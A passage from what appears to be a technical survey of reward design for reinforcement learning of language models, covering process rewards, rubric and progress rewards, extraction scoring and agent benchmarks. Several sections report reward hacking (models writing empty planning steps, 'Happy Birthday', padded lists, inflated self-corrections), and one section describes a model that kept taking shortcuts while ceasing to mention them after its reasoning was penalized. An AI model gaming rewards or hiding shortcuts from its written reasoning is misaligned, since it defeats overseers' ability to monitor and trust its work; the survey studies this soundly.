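A step's credit doesn't include earlier scores, because the step can't affect what came before it. Later scores do count, though some versions give them a little less weight. Subtracting a baseline then gives each step its own advantage, whereas basic GRPO uses the same advantage for the whole solution.

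### From choosing solutions to training on them

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared grading the steps with grading the final answer on grade-school word problems. Final answers were about equally accurate with both, but feedback on the steps led to fewer faulty steps. The next year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released the PRM800K dataset and used a process reward model (PRM) to pick the best of many sampled solutions to harder problems. The PRM picked better than a reward model trained only on final answers. But choosing among solutions is easier than training on the scores, because the model that writes the solutions stays the same and can't learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

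Training on PRM scores proved difficult. As Cheng and colleagues note, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among their failed attempts in 2025, and rewards for the final answer became common in training reasoning models. Models have since become very good at AIME and HMMT, two competitions with short numerical answers, and *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes these benchmarks as saturated. The early comparisons are therefore a poor guide to whether step grading is worthwhile now. Recent work mostly uses step grading where final answers give little help, such as on problems too long for the model to finish, or to catch solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

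### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

The sum has an obvious flaw, which is that a solution can earn more by having more high-scoring steps. Suppose a model writes a four-step solution with a mistake in the third step. The last two columns show the value of each step under the sum and under the alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose, before subtracting a baseline:

| Step | Score | Sum | Minimum |
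|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes a plan | 0.9 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2. Sets up the right equation | 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes an arithmetic mistake | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Continues correctly from the wrong number | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Adding up the step scores gives the plan the highest reward, although the solution is wrong. Ten planning remarks scored 0.9 each would total 9, while a perfect four-step solution could total at most 4 if the maximum score per step is 1.

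This happened in training, and the model learned to write thinking steps without ever solving anything. In the nine-step solution that Cheng and colleagues show, the first three steps were general thinking, and their values under the sum were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The other six steps tried to solve the problem, and all had negative values.

Their alternative, which they call PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If step *w* has the lowest score, then

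$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

If every step scores either 1 or 0, the minimum score over the whole solution equals the product, so taking the minimum is the all-or-nothing reward applied to steps. Graded scores keep somewhat more information, since a solution whose worst step is doubtful gets a higher reward than one with a clear blunder. Steps after the worst one get zero because they can't change the result. The rule still penalizes the two good steps before the mistake, on the grounds that they led to it.

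In practice, the program keeps the ordinary sum but first reweights the scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{e^{-r_1/T} + \dots + e^{-r_n/T}} \times r_i$$

A smaller *T* puts more weight on the lowest score. Training used *T* = 0.1, which puts over 99.9% of the weight on the arithmetic mistake in the example.

The sum collapsed at step 25 of training. By step 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The minimum trained all three models successfully:

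| Model | Untrained | Final answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

In the last column, the model got step scores on every problem and a final-answer reward on a tenth of them. On one benchmark, the models trained with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as those trained on final answers, not counting the work of labelling solution steps and training the PRM.

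The best result, an average of 53.3%, depends heavily on one benchmark. The model scored 82.5% on AMC23, compared with 60.0% after training on final answers alone. On the other four benchmarks it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3%. The two other models kept a lead of more than three points without AMC23, so the combination probably helps, but by less than the best result suggests.

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it when the process reward model (PRM) was the only source of reward. Around step 270, the step scores rose while the answers got worse, and the model ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which processes text from left to right and so scores a harmless remark without information about whether a solution follows. The minimum also rewards stopping early, because adding a step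 can lower it but never raise it. Final-answer rewards on 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent the hacking, because these responses never contain the right answer.

### Credit for intermediate answers

Some problems have intermediate answers that a simple program can check, so they don't need a PRM. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between thinking and stating what they had worked out so far. The training problems were logic puzzles and questions that require combining several facts, both with known intermediate answers.

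They compared three ways to reward those answers. All-or-none pays only if every intermediate answer is right, partial credit pays for each right one, and the time-discounted reward pays more for early ones and adds a bonus if all are right. All three rewards are conditional. The model gets them only if its final answer is correct, its format is valid, and accuracy in the current batch of problems hasn't dropped below the previous batch's by more than a small margin. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percent:

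| Reward for intermediate answers | Knights and Knaves | Musique | GPQA | MMLU | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 28.8 | 41.6 |
| Unconditional | 31.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 39.2 |
| Conditional, partial credit | 49.8 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| Conditional, all-or-none | 51.3 | 69.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 30.8 | 48.9 |
| Conditional, time-discounted | 53.3 | 71.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 31.3 | 50.1 |

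All-or-none grading beat partial credit on every benchmark, but by only 1.1 points on average. On Musique, all the scores are multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 questions, so the lead there probably comes from a single answer. The study also reports the checkpoint with the highest test score from each run, which makes small differences less reliable.

The conditions mattered much more. Unconditional credit for intermediate answers worked worse than no credit for them, and conditional credit beat unconditional credit by at least 8.6 points. Xie, Qiu and colleagues think that without the conditions, the model learns to get intermediate answers right at the expense of the final one. Under the conditional rewards, a wrong solution can't outscore a correct one in the same format, because a solution earns the extra credit only if its final answer is correct. This also makes all-or-none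 grading less harsh than usual, since a model that misses an intermediate answer still gets the reward for a correct final answer.

Rewarding intermediate answers helped more when the model gave them before it had finished thinking. In the normal format, the reward raised the average on four benchmarks from 34.6% to 44.9%. In a variant that postponed the intermediate answers until after all the thinking, the average rose only from 31.7% to 33.1%. This is probably because the model can build on a result once it has stated it.

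### Matching rubric criteria to steps

Most problems don't come with known intermediate answers, but a judge can still check the steps against a rubric. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, first measured how often a single reward for the whole solution misplaces credit. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a language model judge each step. Training on the final answer would penalize correct steps, which made up 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong final answer, and reinforce wrong steps, which made up 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a right one. Half of the solutions with a right final answer had at least one wrong step.

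The SRaR method gives each problem a rubric with three kinds of criteria: good practice, known mistakes, and optional extras such as checking the answer by another method. The judge decides which criteria a solution meets and which step each of them concerns. Each kind has a fixed total number of points, split equally among its criteria. Good practice has a total of 0.8, so if the rubric lists four such criteria, meeting one adds 0.2 to the score of the relevant step. Known mistakes have a total of −1, so if the rubric lists two, making one subtracts 0.5 from the score of the relevant step.

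The program then compares the score of each step with the scores of the same-numbered step in the other rollouts, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage for the final answer:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

Here $R_i$ is rollout *i*'s reward for the final answer and the format, and $d_{k,i}$ is the rubric score of its step *k*. If a solution has an advantage of −1 for its wrong answer, a step with a rubric term of +1.5 still gets +0.5, so training makes that step more likely. *DRACO*, by contrast, never gives positive credit to a step in a below-average rollout. SRaR's matching of steps by number is a weakness, because the third step of one solution may correspond to the second step of another.

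Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was highest with step-wise rubric scores:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answers only | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric scores for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The final-answer row uses DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and the row below it uses the method of Gunjal and colleagues. On the smaller model, going from one rubric score to step-wise scores helped about twice as much as adding a rubric in the first place. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that where credit is placed matters separately from how a grader adds it up. The gain was also largest where solutions were long. On the 20% of Olympiad Bench problems that drew the longest responses from the untrained model, the step-wise version led by 13.4 points. On the larger model, though, nearly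 all the gain came from two of the six benchmarks.

The evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 14 of the step-wise model's solutions had a right answer and no faulty steps, compared with 10 of 29 for the model trained on one rubric score. Xie, Zhao and colleagues also report that step-wise training reduced the share of solutions that went in circles from 48.1% to 26.5%. They describe the circling as reward hacking caused by the single rubric score, but the untrained model's solutions went in circles even more often, at 56.8%. A clearer sign of hacking is the number of self-correction phrases per solution, which rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with one rubric score, but only to 14.8 with step-wise scores.

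When steps are scored individually, the model can also change its reward by dividing its work differently. When Xie, Zhao and colleagues stopped comparing each step's score across rollouts, accuracy fell to 56.8% and the model put all its work into a single step. Cheng and colleagues used a baseline that penalized solutions with more steps, and their model also wrote one extremely long step, which left no separate steps to grade.

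### Rewarding progress towards the answer

A step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer to the answer. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) therefore reward progress instead of correctness. For each problem they take one reference solution and list the results it establishes along the way, such as a lemma or an intermediate quantity, ending with the final answer. They call these results reasoning points. If $\phi(s)$ is the number of points that a rollout has reached by state *s*, each segment of the rollout earns the increase:

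$$\hat{r}_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

Repeating a result adds no reward, and the total reward for a solution can't exceed the number of points. So a model can't raise its reward just by writing more steps, as it could when PRM scores were summed.

Suppose the reference solution has four points, including the answer. Rollout A reaches the first three and then fails, so it earns 3. Rollout B finds the answer by a different method that skips the first three points, so a plain count would give it 1. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues also count a point as reached if the rollout has reached everything that depends on it. Reaching the answer then counts as reaching all four points, so B earns 4.

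The idea is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. They wanted to know what extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. Their solution is to give every state a number, called its potential, and to reward each move by the change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less later rewards count. If it is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every final state also has a potential of zero, this total is the same for all paths from the same start, so it can't change which policy is best. A failed solution therefore loses, at the end, any extra credit it earned along the way.

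This kind of shaping makes no difference under basic GRPO because all rollouts for a prompt start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same amount to every total reward. The shaping can help only if the training method gives different steps different credit.

Progressive point matching lets failed solutions keep their credit, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it. Fu and colleagues prove a similar result in another way. The total reward can't exceed the number of points, and only a solution that reaches the answer earns that maximum. So if some policy always reaches the answer, the best policies under both progress rewards and outcome rewards are exactly those that always reach it.

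The proof needs that condition. Suppose a problem has ten points and there are two policies. One always reaches nine points but never the answer, so its average progress reward is 9 and its success rate is 0%. The other reaches the answer half the time and otherwise reaches two points, so its average is 6 and its success rate is 50%. Progress rewards can therefore favor a policy that never succeeds if something, such as a length limit, makes reliable success impossible. Even when the same policy is best under both measures, training may stall before finding it, as in the simulations of Shang and colleagues.

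Grading the steps should help most on long problems. Suppose a model has a one-half chance of reaching each point once it has reached the prerequisites. The theory predicts that going from 10 points to 20 then weakens the training signal relative to noise by a factor of 32 under an outcome reward, but only by a factor of about 1.4 if the whole solution receives a single reward equal to the share of points reached.

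Fu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on artificial mathematics problems of three lengths. A language model judged which points each solution had reached. These are the success rates in percent after equal amounts of training:

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
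| Share of points reached, whole solution | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points gained in each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The fourth reward, an ordinary fractional reward, did much better than the final-answer reward at length 16, but on the longest problems only credit for individual segments helped. On the shortest problems, segment credit did slightly worse than the final-answer reward. Rewarding the logical correctness of each segment did worse than rewarding the final answer at all three lengths, which supports the idea that a correct step isn't necessarily useful.

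The results on real competition problems were mixed. Progress rewards gave a higher pass@1 than GRPO on final answers on the training problems (25.8% versus 20.3%) and on HMMT 2025 (37.9% versus 35.4%). On AIME 2025, they gave a lower pass@1 (53.5% versus 56.0%).

Progress rewards also worked on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of 8,000 tokens. They outperformed the best rival method, which gives the model the beginning of a reference solution. When tested with 16,000 tokens, the model trained with a limit of 4,000 did at least as well as the one trained with 8,000. The first model never succeeded within its training limit, so all its reward came from intermediate points. The second learned to guess the answer and stop early, possibly because a lucky guess could earn full credit for the points it skipped.

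### Partial marks for proofs

A competition proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a key, so the grader has to assess the argument itself. The International Mathematical Olympiad marks each proof from 0 to 7, and Qu and colleagues used the same scale as a training reward for QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded QED-Nano's attempts.

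In one of these schemes, a proof earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. The scheme also lists claims that earn nothing and caps the total at 5 under certain conditions. It can therefore give most of the credit to the hard part and limit the reward for a proof with a serious gap, unlike a scheme that only counts the share of steps completed.

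This is an outcome reward even though the marks refer to steps, because the grader gives the finished proof a single mark. Qu and colleagues say that the marks encourage gradual improvement, whereas pass/fail grades would give only sparse feedback. Training on such marks works only if the grader gives partial credit consistently.

QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could use up to 2 million tokens per problem, which is close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. These results show that a small model can learn to write proofs with partial marks as its reward. How much the partial marks contributed is unclear, because the model first learned from proofs by a much larger model, and its later training also taught it to continue working from a summary of its earlier reasoning.

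### The cost of grading written reasoning

In most of these studies, the graded steps were part of the solution itself. Many models also write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. Rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought during training can make it less useful for catching cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental case of this. In a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this example to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

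The penalty didn't reduce the shortcuts themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If that figure and the share of unmentioned shortcuts describe the same behavior, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

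A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut raises the reward for the result, the model gets more reward by still using it without mentioning it. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives a framework for predicting which rewards will have this effect. The paper classes some rewards as "in-conflict" and shows that, in a coin-flip tracking task, an in-conflict length penalty made a model use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence.

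Grading the steps of a solution carries less of this risk when the graded text is the work itself. If a rubric penalizes an arithmetic mistake, the model can avoid the penalty by doing the arithmetic correctly. It could also leave the calculation out, but a reward for the final answer discourages that if the model needs the calculation to get the answer right. A sentence about taking a shortcut is only evidence of the shortcut, so the model can delete the sentence and still take the shortcut.

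## How should extracted records and long agent tasks be scored?

A mathematics problem usually has one answer that determines whether the work succeeded. A database record made from an invoice, or a software repair that takes an agent fifty turns, has many results, so the scoring rule has to reflect which of them are useful on their own.

### Fields and whole records

An extraction model reads a document and fills in a record, usually in JSON, a text format that stores each value under a name. Under exact match, a field scores 1 if it matches the reference value, ignoring trivial formatting differences, and 0 otherwise. The fractional reward for the record is the average of its field scores, while all-or-nothing grading gives credit only if every field is correct.

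Per-field accuracy can be much higher than the share of records that are entirely correct. If a model gets each of 11 fields right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only $0.95^{11}$, or about 57%, of its records are perfect. To get 95% of records perfect, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each field.

Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, tested 20 models on 1,777 filled-in US government forms with a median of 11 fields. This table compares the perfect records they measured with the share that independent errors would produce on an 11-field form, in percent:

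| Model | Fields correct | Perfect records | Perfect if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 82.8 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.6 | 78.2 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 64.3 | 56 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 85.6 | 42.4 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 34.2 | 29.3 | under 0.01 |

All five models got more records entirely right than they would if errors in different fields were independent, partly because errors are concentrated in the harder forms. Qwen3-VL 2B, in the last row, is the extreme case. It got 93.3% of fields right on simple forms, but on forms with nested sections it often copied the structure of the requested record instead of filling in the values. Most of its records were therefore either perfect or nearly worthless, so credit for single fields would add little to an all-or-nothing reward. About a third of GPT-4o's records had at least one mistake, but most of those were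 nearly right, so partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards would differ much more for that model.

A perfect-record rule is also very sensitive to mistakes in the reference answers, because one wrong reference value can fail a model that read the form correctly. On 91 of the forms, none of the 18 models that could read images got a perfect score. Barzelay and colleagues checked a sample of these forms by hand and found that most of the top models' errors were problems with the reference answers. They estimate that about 98.5% of the reference values are right after three rounds of checking. If the remaining errors were spread independently, about 15% of 11-field forms would contain at least one.

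In training, a wrong label has the same effect as the faulty program tests described earlier. A correct record loses credit for only one field under partial credit, but it scores 0 under all-or-nothing grading, where the model can score 1 only by repeating the label's mistake.

### Lists and the problem of padding

Field accuracy works when the record has a fixed set of fields. Many extraction tasks ask for a list of unknown length, such as every party to a contract, and then the grader has to count both missing entries and invented ones. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct. Recall is the share of the reference entries that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

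$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2t}{n + m}$$

Here *t* is the number of correct entries, *n* the number the model listed and *m* the number in the reference. Suppose a contract names four parties:

| The model's list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties and one wrong name | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two parties and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
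| All four parties and 16 other names | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A reward based on recall alone would score the padded list highest, whereas F1 scores it lowest. A model trained on recall alone could learn to copy out every name in the document.

But F1 doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Adding an entry raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is greater than $t/(n+m)$, which is half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.75 gains by adding any entry it thinks is more than 37.5% likely to be right, and a model with an F1 of 0.3 gains from anything above 15%. Such guesses may be fine in a search index, but not in a payment system.

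Designers who care more about invented values can penalize them directly. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to read receipts with a reward averaged over 19 fields. An invented value scores −0.5 and a missed one scores 0, because made-up figures are particularly harmful in financial documents. If leaving a field blank earns nothing, a guess raises the expected reward only when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, regardless of how the model does on the rest of the receipt.

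### How extraction models are trained

Most of the recent rewards for extraction give partial credit for content but treat a broken format more strictly. *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the average similarity between each extracted field and its reference value as the reward. Numbers earn credit by relative difference, dates by how far apart they are, and text by closeness of meaning. The reward is zero if the output isn't valid JSON or lacks a required field.

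On 1,000 held-out tasks, the mean reward was 0.507 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.573 after GRPO. Most of that gain seems to come from a rise in the share of outputs with valid JSON, from 79.9% to 89.0%. Invalid outputs score zero, and the mean reward among valid ones rose only from about 0.63 to 0.64. The run is therefore stronger evidence that a strict format rule can teach a model to write valid records than that field-level credit made the contents more accurate.

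Other designs penalize format errors less harshly. In *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), which reads Thai documents and charts, the reward for turning a chart into JSON is F1 over the named values that match. Each type of structural fault, such as heavily repeated text, lowers a multiplier on the reward by 0.1, to a minimum of 0.6. The reward in *Agents-K1* (2026) is 0.7 times F1, plus up to 0.3 for the expected tags and readable JSON. An empty but well-formed record can therefore earn 0.3. In a group where no rollout extracts anything correct, GRPO will reinforce that record as strongly as it would a correct one, as it did with the Lua programs that merely ran.

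The designer also has to choose what the score should average over. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Scale Script-Based Scribes*, trained models to look at one page of a website and write a program that extracts facts from all similar pages. Their method, SCRIBES, runs the program on each page, calculates an F1 score that tolerates small differences in wording, and uses the average score as the reward. When a 14-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for the page it had seen, it scored 1.2 points higher on that page and 7.2 points lower on the others. Partial credit worked here because it covered the pages that users would need. Even the best SCRIBES model reached an average F1 of only 33.2%, so models would probably almost never have received a reward that required perfect extraction from every page.

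*EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward much further. Its models extract events from text, including the word that signals each event, the event's type and the people or things involved. Six rewards measure valid format, F1, whether each extracted phrase appears in the source, over-generation, coverage and the exact boundaries of phrases. Average F1 over seven datasets was 27.4% with only the format and F1 rewards and 30.8% with all six.

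That improvement depends heavily on one dataset, M2E2, where the score rose from 30.2% to 46.1%. Without M2E2, the average gain shrinks from 3.4 points to about 1.4. The 30.2% also looks oddly low, since the same two rewards reached 43.5% on M2E2 in a run that left out another part of the method. That part gives each rollout in a group a different set of irrelevant event types to ignore, so that the rewards vary more. It mattered more than the rewards did. When it was left out, the six-reward version averaged 22.5%, slightly below the two-reward version's 23.6%.

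The error counts show the trade-off between precision and recall more clearly than the averages do. Every added reward reduced invented arguments (the people or things attached to an event) by 2,086 to 3,917 and increased missing arguments by 430 to 2,422. Splitting the reward into more parts lets a designer choose a point on this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how many missed entries are as bad as one invented entry.

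Sometimes two fields are useful only if both are correct. *STAR-OPD* (2026) extracts opinions from text as sets of four linked fields. One part of its reward gives credit only if the target of the opinion and the aspect under discussion are both right, while the rest gives partial credit. A payee and an account number could be scored as a pair in the same way, so that a correct name with someone else's account number would get no credit for either field.

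No published study seems to have trained the same extraction model both ways, once with reward only for perfect records and once with credit for each correct field. The closest is *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to give structured judgments about whether a source supports a claim. With a binary reward, 350 steps of GRPO left F1 below 65, no better than the 64.9 after fine-tuning alone. With credit for components of the output and otherwise identical settings, F1 reached 69.0, and the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 72% to 100%. This is consistent with the fact that GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward, which happens more often with a binary reward. But the result may not carry over to an 11-field form, because the task is different and a model that already gets 57% of its records perfect would have plenty of successes to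 learn from under either rule.

### Four ways to score an agent

Scoring agents poses a further problem because their work changes something, such as a repository or a customer's booking. Benchmarks use several quite different rules to judge the result.

SWE-bench applies the all-or-nothing rule described earlier to two sets of tests. *SWE-World* (2026) calls them fail-to-pass tests, which reproduce the fault, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work.

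The 2024 benchmark tau-bench has an agent act as a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and also checks that the agent told the customer any required information. The score doesn't depend on the order of the agent's steps, so an unusual but valid route isn't penalized. However, the final state can't show whether the agent made lookups that leave the database unchanged. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason to train on a mixture of the final state and the overlap with a reference list of tool calls, since a list alone would penalize harmless changes of order.

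TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company also released in 2024, divides each task into checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Its score reserves half the credit for finishing:

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

The partial score is the average of $S_{\text{full}}$, which is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, and the fraction of checkpoint points the agent earns. An agent that earns four of five points therefore scores 0.4, and earning the last point raises its score to 1. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the checkpoint points on average, so the partial score understates its progress.

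WideSearch, from 2025, asks agents to collect many facts from the web and put them in a table. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 200 questions and three scores, which are F1 over single items, F1 over rows, and the share of tables that are fully correct, called the success rate. Suppose an agent fills in a table of 20 rows and five columns and gets five of the 100 cells wrong. Item F1 is 0.95. Row F1 is also 0.95 if all five mistakes are in one row, but 0.75 if they are in five different rows. The success rate is zero in both cases. When the benchmark came out, the best system produced a fully correct table for only about 5% of the questions. Some later work, such as *FALCA* (2026), reports only item F1 on WideSearch. Item F1 measures coverage well, but readers can't tell from it how often they could use a table without checking it.

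### Training software agents

A reward that requires passing every test is hard to earn. *What Broke & Why* describes a failed attempt to train on about 280 SWE-bench issues with a binary reward, though the book also attributes the failure to the difficulty of the setup. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a training collapse with the same kind of reward, in which agents got zero despite partial progress. Part of the remedy was to submit whatever patch the agent had when its budget ran out, so the tests could grade it. A designer can therefore sometimes get more signal from an all-or-nothing reward by grading unfinished work, without giving credit for passing only some of the tests.

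*CodeLift*, the most thorough comparison of rewards for software agents, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,455 issues from Python repositories, changing only the reward between runs. Rewarding the raw share of tests passed worked far worse here than on competition problems. That run collapsed early (the model's score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps) and ended at step 50.

This is probably because an agent can earn most of the credit by doing nothing. If an issue has 95 pass-to-pass tests and five fail-to-pass tests, an untouched repository earns 0.95. A patch that fixes three of the five failing tests but breaks four passing ones earns 0.94, so training favors leaving the code alone. In the data from *CodeLift*, the average penalty for breaking something under the raw pass rate was 3.71 times the average reward for fixing something. In the run that collapsed, 58.3% of the positive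 credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Competition programs don't have this problem because they are written from scratch, so no tests pass at the start.

One remedy is to take the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, as F1 does with precision and recall. The untouched repository then scores 0 and the imperfect patch 0.74. This reward avoided the collapse but did no better than the all-tests rule on SWE-bench Verified.

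The method that gives *CodeLift* its name goes further. It puts tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches into one group, on the assumption that they probably check the same behavior. The weight of a group depends on how many distinct kinds of patch fail it, and tests that every patch passes get no weight at all. This changed the ranking of two patches for an issue in pandas, a data-analysis library:

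| Tested behavior | Tests | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 3 | 0.375 | pass | fail |
| Module namespace | 1 | 0.375 | fail | pass |
| Block construction | 1 | 0.250 | fail | pass |
| Other tests | 4 | 0 | pass | pass |
| Raw pass rate | | | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted score | | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Patch A passes more tests only because the developers tested the warnings three times. Patch B gets two of the three behaviors right.

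The method also scores the repository each time the agent runs its own tests, and credits each stretch of work according to the state it produced. In one rollout, an agent fixed a fault in NumPy so that all eight tests passed, then rewrote the same code and broke five of them. Credit based only on the final patch would have penalized the correct repair (−0.52) along with the rewrite. Scoring the intermediate state gave the repair +0.14. The extra scoring adds an average of 2.35 test runs per rollout but no extra work for the model.

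These are the scores at pass@1, in percent. SWE-bench Pro has harder issues that often require changes to several files.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| All tests pass | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| Harmonic mean, with intermediate states | 35.55 | 19.36 |
| Weights of Wang and colleagues | 34.45 | 19.50 |
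| Reweighted tests, final patch only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| Reweighted tests, with intermediate states | 38.30 | 20.16 |

On Verified, most of the 3.7-point gain over the all-tests rule came from scoring intermediate states, while on Pro nearly all of the gain came from the new weights. Each row is a single training run, and the published error ranges cover the choice of issues but not random variation between training runs. The identical Lua runs described earlier differed by as much as 3 points. The full method also beat the all-tests rule with a second model and dataset, which makes a real advantage more likely. The results in the middle rows are more doubtful. They fit the results for single programs, where simple partial credit rarely beat the strict rule.

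### Training agents that use tools

Partial credit has a better record on tasks where complete success is very rare at first. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, started with a binary reward and found that every attempt scored zero on too many tasks. It switched to giving credit for each check that an agent's work passed, which was possible only because its training tasks came with detailed checks.

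*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares two rewards on tasks modeled on machine-learning competitions. One gave credit only for a valid format and a gold-medal result, while the other also gave credit for milestones below gold. Qwen3-30B won a medal on 27.3% of the test tasks when trained with milestones and 13.6% without them. These percentages fit a test set of 22 tasks, so the difference is six medals against three. Of the two smaller models, one gained two medals and the other gained one. A bronze medal counted as success in the test but earned only the format credit under the strict reward, so a reward for any medal would have been a fairer all-or-nothing comparison.

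In *MLToolBench* (2026), agents get a binary reward for the outcome, and one version adds a score for each action. The 35-billion-parameter model succeeded on 48.0% of familiar kinds of tasks with the outcome reward alone and 69.2% with action scores. When the experimenters shuffled the scores among similar actions within a task, success was still 59.2%, so about half of the gain didn't depend on crediting the right action. On unfamiliar tasks, action scores raised success only from 44% to 48% over 100 runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

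Several designs score a finished task above an unfinished one. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gives an unfinished task 0.3 times the share of required actions the agent took. A finished task earns up to 1, and deductions for long runs can't lower its reward below 0.3. Apart from a separate penalty for repetition, a failure can therefore at most tie with the slowest success. Without the partial credit, every rollout received the same reward on 38% of the training tasks.

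Counting matched actions can bring back the padding problem, because an agent that makes more calls is more likely to include the right ones. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore sets a call budget that grows with task complexity and penalizes calls beyond it. Removing that penalty lowered the total score across three benchmarks by about 9 points. *ParaAgent* (2026) faces a related problem, since an agent can write a consistent plan that leaves out a tool the task needs. It gives positive credit for planning only if the final outcome meets a condition. On one of its two benchmarks, removing that condition lowered performance more than removing any other part of the reward.

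### Search agents and nearly right answers

Search agents usually give one short answer, so partial credit often means credit for overlapping words. Suppose the reference answer is "12 May 1998". Exact match rejects the correct answer "May 12, 1998". Word-level F1 accepts it, but also gives 0.67 to the wrong date "13 May 1998" and 0 to "1998-05-12", which is the correct date in another format.

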